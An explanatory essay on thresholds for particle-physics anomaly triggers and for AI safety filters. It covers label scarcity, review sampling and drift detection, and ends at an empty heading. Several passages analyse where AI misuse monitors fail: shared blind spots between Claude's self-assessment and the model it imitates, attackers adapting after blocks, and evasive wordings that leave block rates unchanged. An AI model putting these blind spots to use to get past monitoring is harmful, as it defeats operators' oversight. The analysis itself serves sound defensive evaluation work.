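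Physicists can search stored data again, unlike data that a trigger has discarded. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes how CMS physicists applied five methods of finding unusual events to the same collisions from 2016 to 2018. None found a convincing sign of new physics, but new methods can still be tried on the same data.

### Triggers for unexpected events

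CMS has tried to reduce this risk with two machine-learning triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, in its first stage. AXOL1TL scores the list of muons, jets and energy sums that the hardware has already computed. CICADA scores the pattern of energy deposits in the calorimeters, which measure particles' energy, before the hardware has identified any jets.

The researchers trained both models on events that CMS had recorded at random, so they did not have to specify what a target looks like. The basic method is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the event from them. It learns to reconstruct common events well but tends to do badly on unusual ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as a score of how unusual an event is.

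Neither trigger has time to run a large autoencoder on every event. For CICADA, the researchers trained a smaller network to predict the large one's score directly. The 2024 version of AXOL1TL skipped the reconstruction and scored an event by adding up the squares of its compressed numbers. This worked because training had pulled those numbers towards zero for ordinary events. Each model takes 50 to 80 billionths of a second to produce a score.

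A high score means only that an event differs from the training data. It isn't a probability of new physics, and a faulty part of the detector could also cause a high score. The scale of the scores can change with the model. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, went back to scoring events by reconstruction error. For most simulated signals, it caught more events than the fourth version at the same total rate, but a threshold set for the fourth version could not have been reused for the fifth.

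During 2024 the two CMS triggers selected more than four billion events, including almost 740 million that no other first-stage algorithm would have kept. According to Vami, these extra events account for less than 1% of the first stage's total rate. Physicists could clearly see two known particles among the events AXOL1TL selected, the J/ψ and the rarer Z boson, and the selection favoured the Z boson more strongly. AXOL1TL can therefore pick out some rare events without being told what to look for, though it may still miss an unknown particle. The CMS Collaboration says its physicists need to analyse the new data further before drawing conclusions about physics.

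ATLAS introduced its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, in 2025. It has an autoencoder-based model in a hardware stage and another in a software stage, and the second examines only events that the first has accepted. Sugizaki (2025) gives their targets as 500 and 10 events a second, respectively, not counting events that other triggers would keep.

GELATO was still running below those targets in 2026. Giacalone gives rates of one event a second in hardware and one every ten seconds in software. Addepalli (2026), in slides from June, reports 500 a second in hardware but the same rate in software. ATLAS was still studying how much computing the software stage needed. The two hardware rates may come from different steps in bringing the trigger into service. Addepalli also describes running the full chain near the end of some runs, when pileup was lower, to check that it was stable.

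None of these triggers is selecting collisions while the LHC is shut down. CERN expects the upgraded collider to start in 2030 and eventually to produce collisions at up to ten times the LHC's original design rate. Thresholds from 2026 will be of little use in those conditions.

### A threshold set by a recording rate

Physicists choose an anomaly trigger's threshold from the number of events a second they can afford to give it. If *R₀* is the rate of crossings, a threshold *T* produces a rate of

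R = R₀ × P(s(x) ≥ T)

A trigger that keeps 500 out of 40 million events each second needs a threshold that only one event in 80,000 reaches. Since almost all events are ordinary, this in effect limits the false-positive rate to 0.00125%, which is 80 times stricter than the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues chose for their language-model filter.

Such a strict threshold is hard to set accurately. In a random sample of two million events, only about 25 would reach it, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 20%.

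The calculation also has to allow for overlap, because an event that another trigger already keeps takes up no extra space. *DECADE* (Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines a trigger's unique rate as the total rate with it minus the total rate without it. Physicists lower the new trigger's threshold until its unique rate reaches the budget, so the threshold also depends on the other triggers. If they tightened the H_T rule, the anomaly trigger's unique rate would rise even if its scores and threshold stayed the same.

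CMS moved towards live use gradually. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) reports that physicists first ran AXOL1TL on test hardware during collisions in 2023, using a model trained on random events from 2018. They chose thresholds to explore a range of rates rather than imitate real operation. In 2024 they tested five thresholds, from "very tight" to "very loose". *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that the triggers ran stably.

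A trigger that is stable for a month may not stay stable. The CMS Collaboration warns that changes in pileup or in the detector's response can alter the models' scores, so the models need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. It also says that thresholds with controlled rates make live deployment practical.

### What happens as the beams fade

Pileup falls over the hours of a run because collisions use up the protons in the beams. Fewer overlapping collisions produce fewer jets, so H_T tends to be lower. If the threshold stays the same, fewer events reach it.

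The earlier bell-curve model, in which ordinary events score 0 on average and targets score 3, illustrates the effect. The threshold is initially set so that one in 400 ordinary events reaches it. All scores then fall by 0.5.

| | Events kept per second | Share of targets kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start of the run | 100,000 | 58% |
| Lower scores, same threshold | 19,000 | 38% |
| Lower scores, threshold lowered by 0.5 | 100,000 | 58% |

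With a fixed threshold, the trigger misses more targets while four-fifths of its recording capacity goes unused. But a lower threshold from the start would make the trigger exceed its capacity early in the run, when pileup is highest.

Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, simulated this shift for a simplified trigger with two parts, an H_T threshold and an anomaly detector. Simulated events have no order in time, so the researchers sorted them roughly from high pileup to low. They set each threshold to accept 100,000 events a second at the start and kept it fixed. They tested each part separately and gave it the whole recording budget.

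Both rates fell steadily. The triggers also kept a shrinking share of two simulated signals: pairs of top quarks, and an exotic decay of the Higgs boson into four bottom quarks. The anomaly detector drifted even though the researchers had included a measure of pileup among its 25 inputs, hoping it would learn to adjust as pileup changed.

### A controller that moves the threshold

Emami and colleagues then let a simple controller adjust the threshold during the run. Household thermostats and many industrial machines use related methods. The controller works on one batch of events after another:

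1. It measures the share of events in the batch that the trigger accepts and converts this into a rate.
2. It subtracts the target of 100,000 a second to get an error *e*.
3. It changes the threshold by an amount that depends on the error and on how much the error has changed since the previous batch.
4. The trigger uses the new threshold for the next batch.

The change in the threshold is

ΔT = K_p × e + K_d × (e − e_previous)

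The threshold rises when the trigger accepts too many events and falls when it accepts too few. The researchers found that the second term, which reacts to the direction of the error, helped only modestly. They also tried a term for the accumulated error but dropped it because it made no significant difference. They found the constants K_p and K_d by trying many values in simulation.

The controller needs no labels because it only counts accepted events. In the simulation, it kept the rate close to its target. By the end of the run, the trigger had recorded up to about 70% more signal events than one with a fixed threshold.

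The researchers also tested the controller on real collisions, though not in a working trigger. They replayed a 2016 CMS run that lasted 16 hours and 28 minutes, using 1.99 million events that CMS had recorded at random. They had trained the anomaly detector on a different run. The controller received 20,000 events at a time, so it updated the threshold about every ten minutes. It again held the rate steady with the constants chosen in simulation, and the gain in signal events was up to 25%.

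The test used real background events but simulated signal events, which the researchers matched to real events with the same amount of pileup. The 25% gain therefore depends on how well the simulation describes top quarks and the exotic Higgs decay. Both percentages are the best results among the triggers and signals tested.

Much of the gain probably comes from using capacity that the fixed threshold leaves idle. That benefit is real, but the comparison may overstate the controller's advantage. Operators at the LHC commonly relax some limits by hand as the beams fade, for instance by recording a larger fraction of the events that pass a high-rate trigger. These adjustments would leave less idle capacity for an automatic controller to use.

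The small batches limited how steady the rate could be. At one event in 400, a batch of 20,000 contains about 50 accepted events, and that number varies by about 14% by chance. A controller can't distinguish such a fluctuation from a real change. In a working trigger, the controller could count many more events, so this noise would be much smaller.

A real trigger has many thresholds, and countless combinations of them give the same total rate. Emami and colleagues therefore built a second controller that chooses the H_T and anomaly thresholds together. In its simplest form, it minimises

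|r − 100 kHz| / 4 kHz + (1 − ε) / 0.05

where *r* is the total rate in thousands of events a second (kHz) and ε is the share of simulated signal events that the trigger keeps. A deviation of 4,000 events a second from the target rate thus counts as much as losing five percentage points of the signals. After each batch, the controller tries nearby pairs of thresholds and averages the best pairs from the last five batches. It performed almost as well as an imaginary controller that knew the next batch in advance.

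This controller has an obvious bias, because it rewards the trigger for keeping signals that physicists have already simulated. It could therefore take capacity away from the anomaly detector, and so from unexpected events. A second version counters this by aiming to reserve half the total rate for events that only the anomaly detector would keep. A third version accounts for computing load by assuming that each event from the anomaly detector takes four times as much processing power as one that only the H_T rule accepted. In the simulation, this version relied mainly on H_T.

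Keeping the rate constant can also hide a fault. If a noisy part of the detector gave many events high scores, the controller would raise the threshold until the rate returned to normal, and the trigger would discard real targets. A moving threshold also complicates later analysis, since physicists need to know which threshold applied to each event to work out what the trigger missed. Emami and colleagues list this record-keeping and the role of human intervention among the unsolved problems.

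### The pull towards energetic events

A trigger can keep a stable rate and still select the wrong events. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis argue that anomaly triggers favour events with many particles and high momentum. Such events are rare in the training data, so an autoencoder learns little about them and gives them high scores. But ordinary triggers already keep many of these events. Both kinds of trigger could miss an unknown light particle that produced only low-momentum debris.

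The CMS Collaboration acknowledges this preference in AXOL1TL and CICADA. The bias isn't total, since many of the events that only these two triggers kept were below the other triggers' thresholds. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes CICADA as especially good at finding events with many low-energy particles.

DECADE, the method that Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis propose, replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the quantities ordinary triggers use. Let *u* stand for these quantities, such as the momentum of the strongest jet. DECADE looks for a threshold T(u) that satisfies

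P(s(x) ≥ T(u), given u) = q

for ordinary events, where *q* is the share the trigger can afford to keep. Suppose one energetic event in 50 scores above 6, but only one gentle event in 10,000 does. A single threshold of 6 would select almost nothing but energetic events. With *q* set to one in 200, DECADE would raise the threshold for energetic events and lower it for gentle ones until the trigger kept one in 200 of each. An event then has to be unusual compared with others of similar momentum.

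Quantile regression estimates T(u) from a sample of background events. It trains a model to predict a threshold from *u* and penalises each error by

- (1 − q) × (s − T) if the score *s* is at or above the predicted threshold *T*
- q × (T − s) if the score is below it

When *q* is 0.5%, the penalty for a score one unit above the threshold is 199 times the penalty for a score one unit below it, so the average penalty is smallest when 0.5% of the scores lie above the threshold. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis made the prediction with a small set of decision trees, and estimated that a chip could evaluate them in 8 nanoseconds while the anomaly model was computing its score.

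A test of DECADE on simulated events used two ordinary triggers, one for jets and one for photons, and set the anomaly trigger to accept 1,350 events a second that neither of them accepted. Without DECADE, the anomaly trigger had to accept 1,620 events a second in total to reach that rate, so 83% of its selection was new. With DECADE, it accepted 1,420, of which 95% were new. It also caught many more low-momentum pairs of photons, especially in events without jets, but did slightly worse than without DECADE on events with several jets and a high H_T.

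These results show that the method works in principle, but a real trigger would have coarser measurements and many more rules. The photon pairs came from a known process that stood in for new particles. DECADE's threshold varies with momentum but doesn't by itself adjust over time, so if the detector's response shifts, the fitted function T(u) can go out of date just as a single-number threshold can. Including pileup in *u* might help with drift during a run, though Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis did not test this.

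### The events kept at random

All this work depends on a small stream of events that CMS keeps regardless of their score. A random trigger selects them and requires only that two filled bunches were crossing. Physicists use these zero-bias events to train anomaly detectors and choose thresholds. They also measure losses by applying a trigger's rule to this sample and examining the events it would have rejected. Emami and colleagues could test lower thresholds on an old run only because CMS had kept events that scored below the original thresholds.

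In that run, the stream contained about 34 events a second, roughly one crossing in a million. This is enough to measure how often a trigger accepts ordinary events, at least if its threshold isn't too strict. But a target that occurs once in a billion crossings would probably not appear among the 1.99 million random events.

Its absence from the random sample would also prove little. If a kind of event never appears in a random sample of *n*, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1.5 in a million for this run. At 30 million crossings a second, such events could have occurred 45 times a second, or about 2.7 million times over the whole run, without appearing in the sample. Physicists have to rely on simulation to estimate how many rare targets a trigger misses, and they can simulate only the particles they have thought of.

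## What later review can and cannot recover

CMS cannot review the collisions its trigger rejected, except for the few it kept at random. The operator of a chat service or platform can usually store everything its filter processed and review it later. Review can correct some decisions, for instance by restoring a removed post, and can estimate how often the filter errs, but it does both far better for false alarms than for misses.

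### Labels that depend on the decision

A judge can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing the defendant on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example of data in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. An algorithm tested on those outcomes is tested only on defendants whom judges thought safe enough to release.

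Let *y* be 1 if an item is a target, and let *t* be 1 if the decision-maker lets it through. The data contain *y* only where *t* = 1. An operator wants to know P(*y* = 1, given *x*) for all items with features *x*, but the data give

P(y = 1, given x and t = 1)

These two probabilities can differ if the decision-maker also used information that is missing from *x*. Judges notice how a defendant behaves in court, for example, so two people with identical records may pose different risks and get different decisions.

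A filter with a fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, because its decision depends only on the score, but the usual correction for selective data can't account for the items the filter blocks. That correction gives extra weight to the kinds of item that rarely appear in the data. A fixed threshold blocks every item whose score reaches it, so the data contain no outcomes for such items to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the related point that standard corrections often fail even if the decision-maker used no hidden information.

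Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. They start with the cases of the most lenient judge, which have the most outcomes because that judge released the most people. They then let the algorithm "jail" the riskiest of those released until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare how often the defendants released by each failed to return to court. The method needs judges who differ in strictness and receive similar cases. A monitor with a single frozen threshold provides no differences in strictness, so the method can't be used on its decisions.

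For the same reason, an operator may be able to test a lower threshold on old data, but not a higher one. At a lower threshold, the filter will block some items that it used to pass, and their outcomes may already be on record. At a higher threshold, it will pass items that it used to block, and nobody knows how those would have turned out. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the evaluation data come from the decision system people want to improve.

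*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) studies a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out the right answer only for those it accepts, much as a person has to bite an apple to know whether it is good. A learner that rejects every doubtful apple will never find out how many good ones it has thrown away. To learn more, it must sometimes accept an apple that it predicts is bad.

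Safety filters often have the opposite gap as well. Their operators review flagged requests but seldom look at the others, and a person who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it. As a result, most labels are for blocked requests, and the dangerous requests that the filter missed go unnoticed.

### Sampling a million requests

In the earlier example, the filter blocked 10,089 of a million requests, 90 of them harmful, and passed 989,911, ten of them harmful. If a reviewer reads 100 of the blocked requests at random, an average of 0.9 will be harmful. If the reviewer finds exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the number of false alarms runs from about 9,540 to 10,086. The reviewer can thus estimate the false-positive rate to within about 5% after an hour of reading.

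The same sample gives almost no information about how many attacks the filter stopped. Finding one harmful request in a sample of 100 is consistent with anything from three to about 550 harmful ones among all the blocked requests.

Misses are even harder to find. A random sample of 10,000 passed requests would take about 83 hours to read and contain 0.1 misses on average, so the reviewer would find none nine times out of ten. If the reviewer found none, the whole stream could still contain up to about 300 misses, and the filter's true-positive rate could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the ten misses, the operator would have to review about 256,000 requests, more than a year's work for one person.

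An operator can do better by reviewing more of the requests that scored close to the threshold, since misses are probably more common there. It must then correct for the uneven sampling. If *qᵢ* is the probability that request *i* enters the sample, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the reviewer finds it harmful, the estimated number of misses is

M = the sum, over all reviewed requests, of yᵢ / qᵢ

A miss found in review that had a one-in-20 chance of being reviewed counts as 20 misses, because about 19 similar ones probably went unreviewed. Horvitz and Thompson published this inverse-probability estimate in 1952. It is correct on average for any set of probabilities, as long as every request has some chance of review.

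The table compares three ways to allocate just under 10,000 reviews, assuming that six of the ten misses scored just below the threshold, three in the middle and one very low.

| Score | Passed requests | Misses | Even sample | Moderately weighted | Strongly weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 9,911 | 6 | 1% | 15% | 50% |
| Middle | 80,000 | 3 | 1% | 3.5% | 5% |
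| Low | 900,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Average number of misses found | | | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Standard error of the estimate | | | 31 | 17 | 33 |

The strongly weighted sample finds the most misses but estimates their number no more accurately than the even sample. This is because a low-scoring miss has only a one-in-1,000 chance of review and would add 1,000 to the estimate if reviewed. The moderately weighted sample is close to the best design for estimating the number, which sets each request's chance of review in proportion to the square root of its probability of being harmful. An operator who wants examples of misses should therefore concentrate on requests near the threshold, but estimating how many there are requires spending much of the review budget on requests that look harmless.

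Even the best of these standard errors is larger than the true number of misses. Ten times as much traffic and ten times as many reviews would reduce it to about half the true number. A small service might need most of a year to collect that much data, and the average would not show a shift in the data during that time.

Reviewers' own mistakes can ruin the estimate too. If a reviewer wrongly calls one harmless request in 1,000 harmful, an even sample of 10,000 passed requests will produce about ten false misses and 0.1 real ones. Scaled up to all passed requests, the estimate is roughly 1,000 misses instead of ten. A careful operator would have a second person check every apparent miss before dividing it by its small probability of being sampled.

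### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Reviewers can also make decisions in place of the filter, instead of only measuring how well it decides. To test how much this would help, Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), gave language models about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public safety tests. The six general-purpose models in the main comparison had an average error rate of 26%. When Hu removed the half of the items each model was least confident about, as if a person would decide those, the error rate on the rest fell to 15%.

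If the reviewers made no mistakes, the overall error rate would therefore be about 7.5%. Reviewing a random half would have reduced it to 13%, so the models' confidence helped find their errors.

Sending the items with the lowest confidence to a reviewer helped some models much more than others. With half the items under review, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo 2 7B's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, although its confidence was among the best matched to its average accuracy. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items, and it gave high confidence to too many of its mistakes. Hu reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by rescaling their confidence, but this left the items in the same order, so the same ones went to the reviewer. Rabanser and Papernot found the same limit for classifiers that can decline to decide.

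No chat service could have people review half its traffic. Review would also be less productive than Hu's balanced test suggests if only one request in 10,000 were harmful, because nearly every doubtful item would then be harmless.

### Four sources of late labels

After a decision, operators can get labels from random audits, blocked items they release on purpose, appeals, and a slower model run over stored data.

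| Source | What it measures best | Main bias or gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | False alarms | Few or no misses in the sample, and reviewers' errors | Staff time |
| Random release of blocked items | What blocked items would have led to | Outcomes that nobody reports | Targets that get through |
| Appeals | Particular wrong blocks | Users choose whether to appeal | Staff time and delay for users |
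| A second model | Possible misses across all stored traffic | Mistakes that both models make | Computation |

Random release tests a filter's decisions by letting through some of the items it would have blocked. Michael Manapat, then at the payments company Stripe, described this method for fraud filters in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. The company lets a small random share of the payments it would have blocked go ahead, with a lower probability for the more suspicious ones. Some weeks later, it sees which cardholders disputed the charge. Because it chose the probabilities, it can weight each outcome by the inverse of that payment's probability of release and estimate how many good payments the filter stops.

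This works for payments because the loss on each one is limited and the victim usually complains. Neither is true of a request for help with a weapon. If the operator in the example released 1% of its blocks, it would release about 101 requests, of which 0.9 would be harmful on average. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm and a miss as 10,000, each release would add about 89 units of expected harm and avoid about one. The operator would also learn very little, since an attacker who gets a useful answer doesn't report it. If a single miss could lead to a catastrophe, an operator can't justify releasing blocked requests at random to collect labels.

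A safer alternative is to have the model write the answer and show it only to a reviewer. The reviewer can then judge whether the answer would have been dangerous, but not what the user wanted it for.

### Running a second model over the records

A model that is too slow or expensive to screen live traffic can still check it overnight. Anthropic did this after discovering that it had run contractors' conversations without its biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, and 62 came from neither.

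Staff read those 62 transcripts and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the testers, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading 92 transcripts is a reasonable way to check for false alarms but a much weaker way to check for misses, because any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to recognise would have stayed among the millions that staff had no reason to open. Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were too short to raise the risk by much, which is some reassurance that doesn't depend on Sonnet 5.

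A review's findings also depend on which records it includes. Anthropic assessed incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the open internet during security tests. The assessment left out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, though Anthropic planned to examine the transcripts from those tests. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could reveal cases that a narrower review would miss.

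### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has built a cheaper version of the second reading into its service, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused. It adds a sentence of explanation. The user doesn't see any of this.

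The check takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at less than 2%, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Self-assessment has been running since June 2026 and, as Business Today explains, it flags conversations for later investigation but does not block them.

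At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Neither percentage is a true-positive rate, because the stronger classifier can be wrong. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations. The stronger classifier flags 70 of them and 30 harmless ones, and self-assessment agrees with 78 of those 100 flags. Those 78 could include anywhere from 48 to 70 harmful conversations. Self-assessment might also catch any number of the 30 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Its true-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 100%.

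If Anthropic measured the 1% against the same classifier, that figure has a similar problem, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false alarm. Such conversations exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that the system has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

The two models may also make the same mistakes. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for these assessments on examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then rewarded it for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the classifier used for comparison resembles Mythos Preview, high agreement partly measures how well Claude was trained to imitate Mythos Preview. An attack that fools Mythos Preview could also fool Claude, and the agreement rate would not fall.

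Tests on prompts with known answers avoid this circularity. Axios's *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic developed with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In a test, it caught 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Because the prompts were synthetic, the testers knew which ones were harmful, so 94.8% is a real true-positive rate. But that rate applies only to prompts like those in the test, and real attackers may write differently.

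A 1% false-positive rate would also be too high for a system that sent every flag to a person. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer every night and passes on accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. This is a sensible way to get more evidence from a noisy signal. If an account has 100 harmless conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of five or more flags is 0.34%. But the flags on a real account won't be independent, because a virologist who sets off the system once will probably keep doing so all week.

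One advantage of delay is that a hidden flag, unlike a block, doesn't show attackers which attempts were detected. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they learned from each block what to change. However, a harmless customer also has nothing to contest until the company acts on the flag.

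凤凰网 reports that the system detected more than 100,000 child abuse violations by a single customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the US centre for missing and exploited children. A discovery like this can stop further abuse and help the police, but it can't take back answers already delivered.

### Who appeals

Appeals supply labels from the people who know best what they meant, but those people choose whether to appeal. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes a similar problem in medicine, where whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how much money they have and how bad their symptoms are. Researchers who knew each person's probability of going could correct for this selection. An operator knows the probability of review in an audit because it sets that probability, but it has to guess how likely each person is to appeal.

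Suppose 2% of the 9,999 harmless users blocked in the example appeal, as do 20% of the 90 harmful ones. The operator receives about 218 appeals and, if it judges them correctly, reverses 92% of them, while the true share of wrong blocks is 99%. If only 0.2% of the harmless users appealed, the reversal rate would be about 53% with the same filter. A falling reversal rate may therefore mean that the filter has improved or that fewer wrongly blocked users are appealing.

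Some blocks are hard to appeal because the people affected can't easily detect them. A consultant writing in Search Engine Journal describes an international publisher whose pages OpenAI's browsing tools had refused to open since May 2026. The refused visits never reached the publisher's servers, so they didn't appear in its logs. OpenAI offered no public way to request a review, so the publisher had to collect evidence and go through customer support, which was still checking whether the block was intentional. This is one consultant's account of one client, but any site owner who didn't test for this kind of block would have had little chance of noticing it.

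Business customers may soon provide more labels. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic opened a monitoring service in November 2026. A customer's own security team reviews flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, which doesn't see the text. These reports should help Anthropic count false alarms, but they cover only flagged conversations. The customer keeps the other conversations and could check a random sample of them for misses, which Anthropic can't do.

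### YouTube and Facebook in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their human reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software make more removal decisions alone. The change amounted to a natural experiment that outsiders can learn from, because both companies published their figures every quarter.

YouTube said that it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and that it chose to remove too much. Its enforcement reports give these approximate numbers for videos:

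| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Successful appeals | 25% | about 50% |

Removals nearly doubled, and so did the success rate of appeals. Users appealed about the same share of removals as before, so it is less likely that the success rate rose because a different group of people was appealing. The most natural explanation is that a larger share of the removals was wrong. The figures can't isolate the effect of automation, though, because other things changed too, including what people posted during lockdown and the number of staff handling appeals, which YouTube increased.

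Appeals also give little indication of how many removals were wrong. The 160,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of all removals. If the removals that owners didn't appeal were wrong as often as those they did, YouTube would have wrongly removed more than five million videos. The true number is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but only a random audit of the removed videos could have settled it.

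Facebook's results varied by type of content. Removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million posts in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, which the company attributed to better software and coverage of more languages. Over the same period, its actions against content about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to about 0.9 million. Facebook relied more on human reviewers for that material and had fewer of them. An outsider who saw only the total number of removals would have missed the drop.

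Facebook also couldn't always offer appeals in those months. Users could still register their disagreement, and the company restored some posts, but the number of appeals fell sharply for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Because it was short of reviewers, the company got fewer labels just when it was relying more on its software.

### Appeals under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to give users at least six months to contest a removal. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means" and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. A filter may still make the original decision alone, so the law guarantees human involvement only for users who complain. It does not specify how closely staff must examine each case.

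The European Commission has reported that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions from 2024 onwards and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. That percentage includes decisions that people made and leaves out decisions that nobody challenged, so it isn't the filters' error rate. Some platforms also make it easier to complain than others, so we can learn little about whose filter is better by comparing their reversal rates.

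Users who lose can take the case to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, said in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of the first 1,500 or so cases it decided. This figure includes cases that the user won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the post. An independent reviewer cannot judge an item that a filter removed if the platform has deleted it or withholds it.

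## Detecting drift without waiting for labels

Audits, appeals and second readings produce labels only after the filter has acted, and they rarely find the harmful requests it missed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error message, so periodic checks may take days or weeks to find the problem. Operators who want an earlier warning have to monitor what they can measure immediately, such as the requests, their scores and the share the filter blocks. None of these is an error rate, and each can stay steady while the filter gets worse.

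### What a steady block rate can hide

In the earlier example, the filter blocked 10,089 of a million requests, and 90 of those were harmful. If it stopped catching harmful requests, the number of blocks would fall by 0.9%, to 9,999. Chance makes the number vary by about 100 from one million requests to the next, so the operator would have no reason to suspect a problem. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.009% would fully offset the drop.

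The block rate is much better at revealing a rise in false alarms, because almost every block is a false alarm. After the worst update that Shire and Kim tested, the jump in false alarms would be obvious within a few hundred requests. The block rate would also have revealed their one case of failing open, because that update lowered the scores of both harmless and harmful prompts. But if attackers find a wording that scores low and other users' prompts don't change, the block rate will hardly change.

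### Comparing recent scores with old ones

A common way to look for drift is to compare the latest scores with a stored sample from before the filter went into service. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this in three steps:

1. Take the most recent *w* scores, for example the last 100.
2. For each value *x*, find the share of recent scores at or below *x* and the share of reference scores at or below *x*.
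3. Find the largest difference between the two shares.

In symbols, the test statistic is

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If half the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 30% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.2. With each new request, the window moves forward by one and D is recalculated. Leong keeps the reference sample fixed, because a reference updated with new traffic could gradually fill with drifted scores, making the drift harder to detect.

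The KS test can miss a change that greatly affects a filter. In the earlier bell-curve model, raising every score by 0.5 increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4% and gives a D of about 0.20. With 100 recent scores and a very large reference sample, a single test is significant at the 5% level if D is at least about 0.14, so it would probably detect this rise. But in the earlier example where 2% of harmless items cross the threshold and triple the false-positive rate, D is only about 0.02. That difference would be significant only with roughly 4,600 recent scores, whereas counting blocks would show it within about 500 requests.

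The test can also flag drift that doesn't change the filter's decisions. For example, D may be large when many very low scores rise slightly.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings instead of scores, so it can detect changes in the requests that leave the scores alone. It uses a similarity between two embeddings *x* and *y*,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The number σ determines how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The statistic is then

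MMD² = average k within the window + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between them

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between pairs of recent requests, 0.5 between pairs of old ones, and 0.4 between a recent and an old one. MMD² is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the requests haven't changed, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. To find out how large MMD² can get by chance, Leong shuffled the reference embeddings 1,000 times, split them into two groups each time, and recalculated it.

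In Leong's tests, MMD detected the shift in all 120 shifted streams as soon as a window of 100 items was full. But it could also raise an alarm when a new topic in the news changes the embeddings without affecting the filter's accuracy.

For both methods, a larger window makes a real change easier to distinguish from chance but takes longer to fill. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) found that detection generally improved as they enlarged the window from 16 to 64 aerial images. They timed only the computation and warn that waiting for enough images adds to the delay.

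### False alarms from repeated tests

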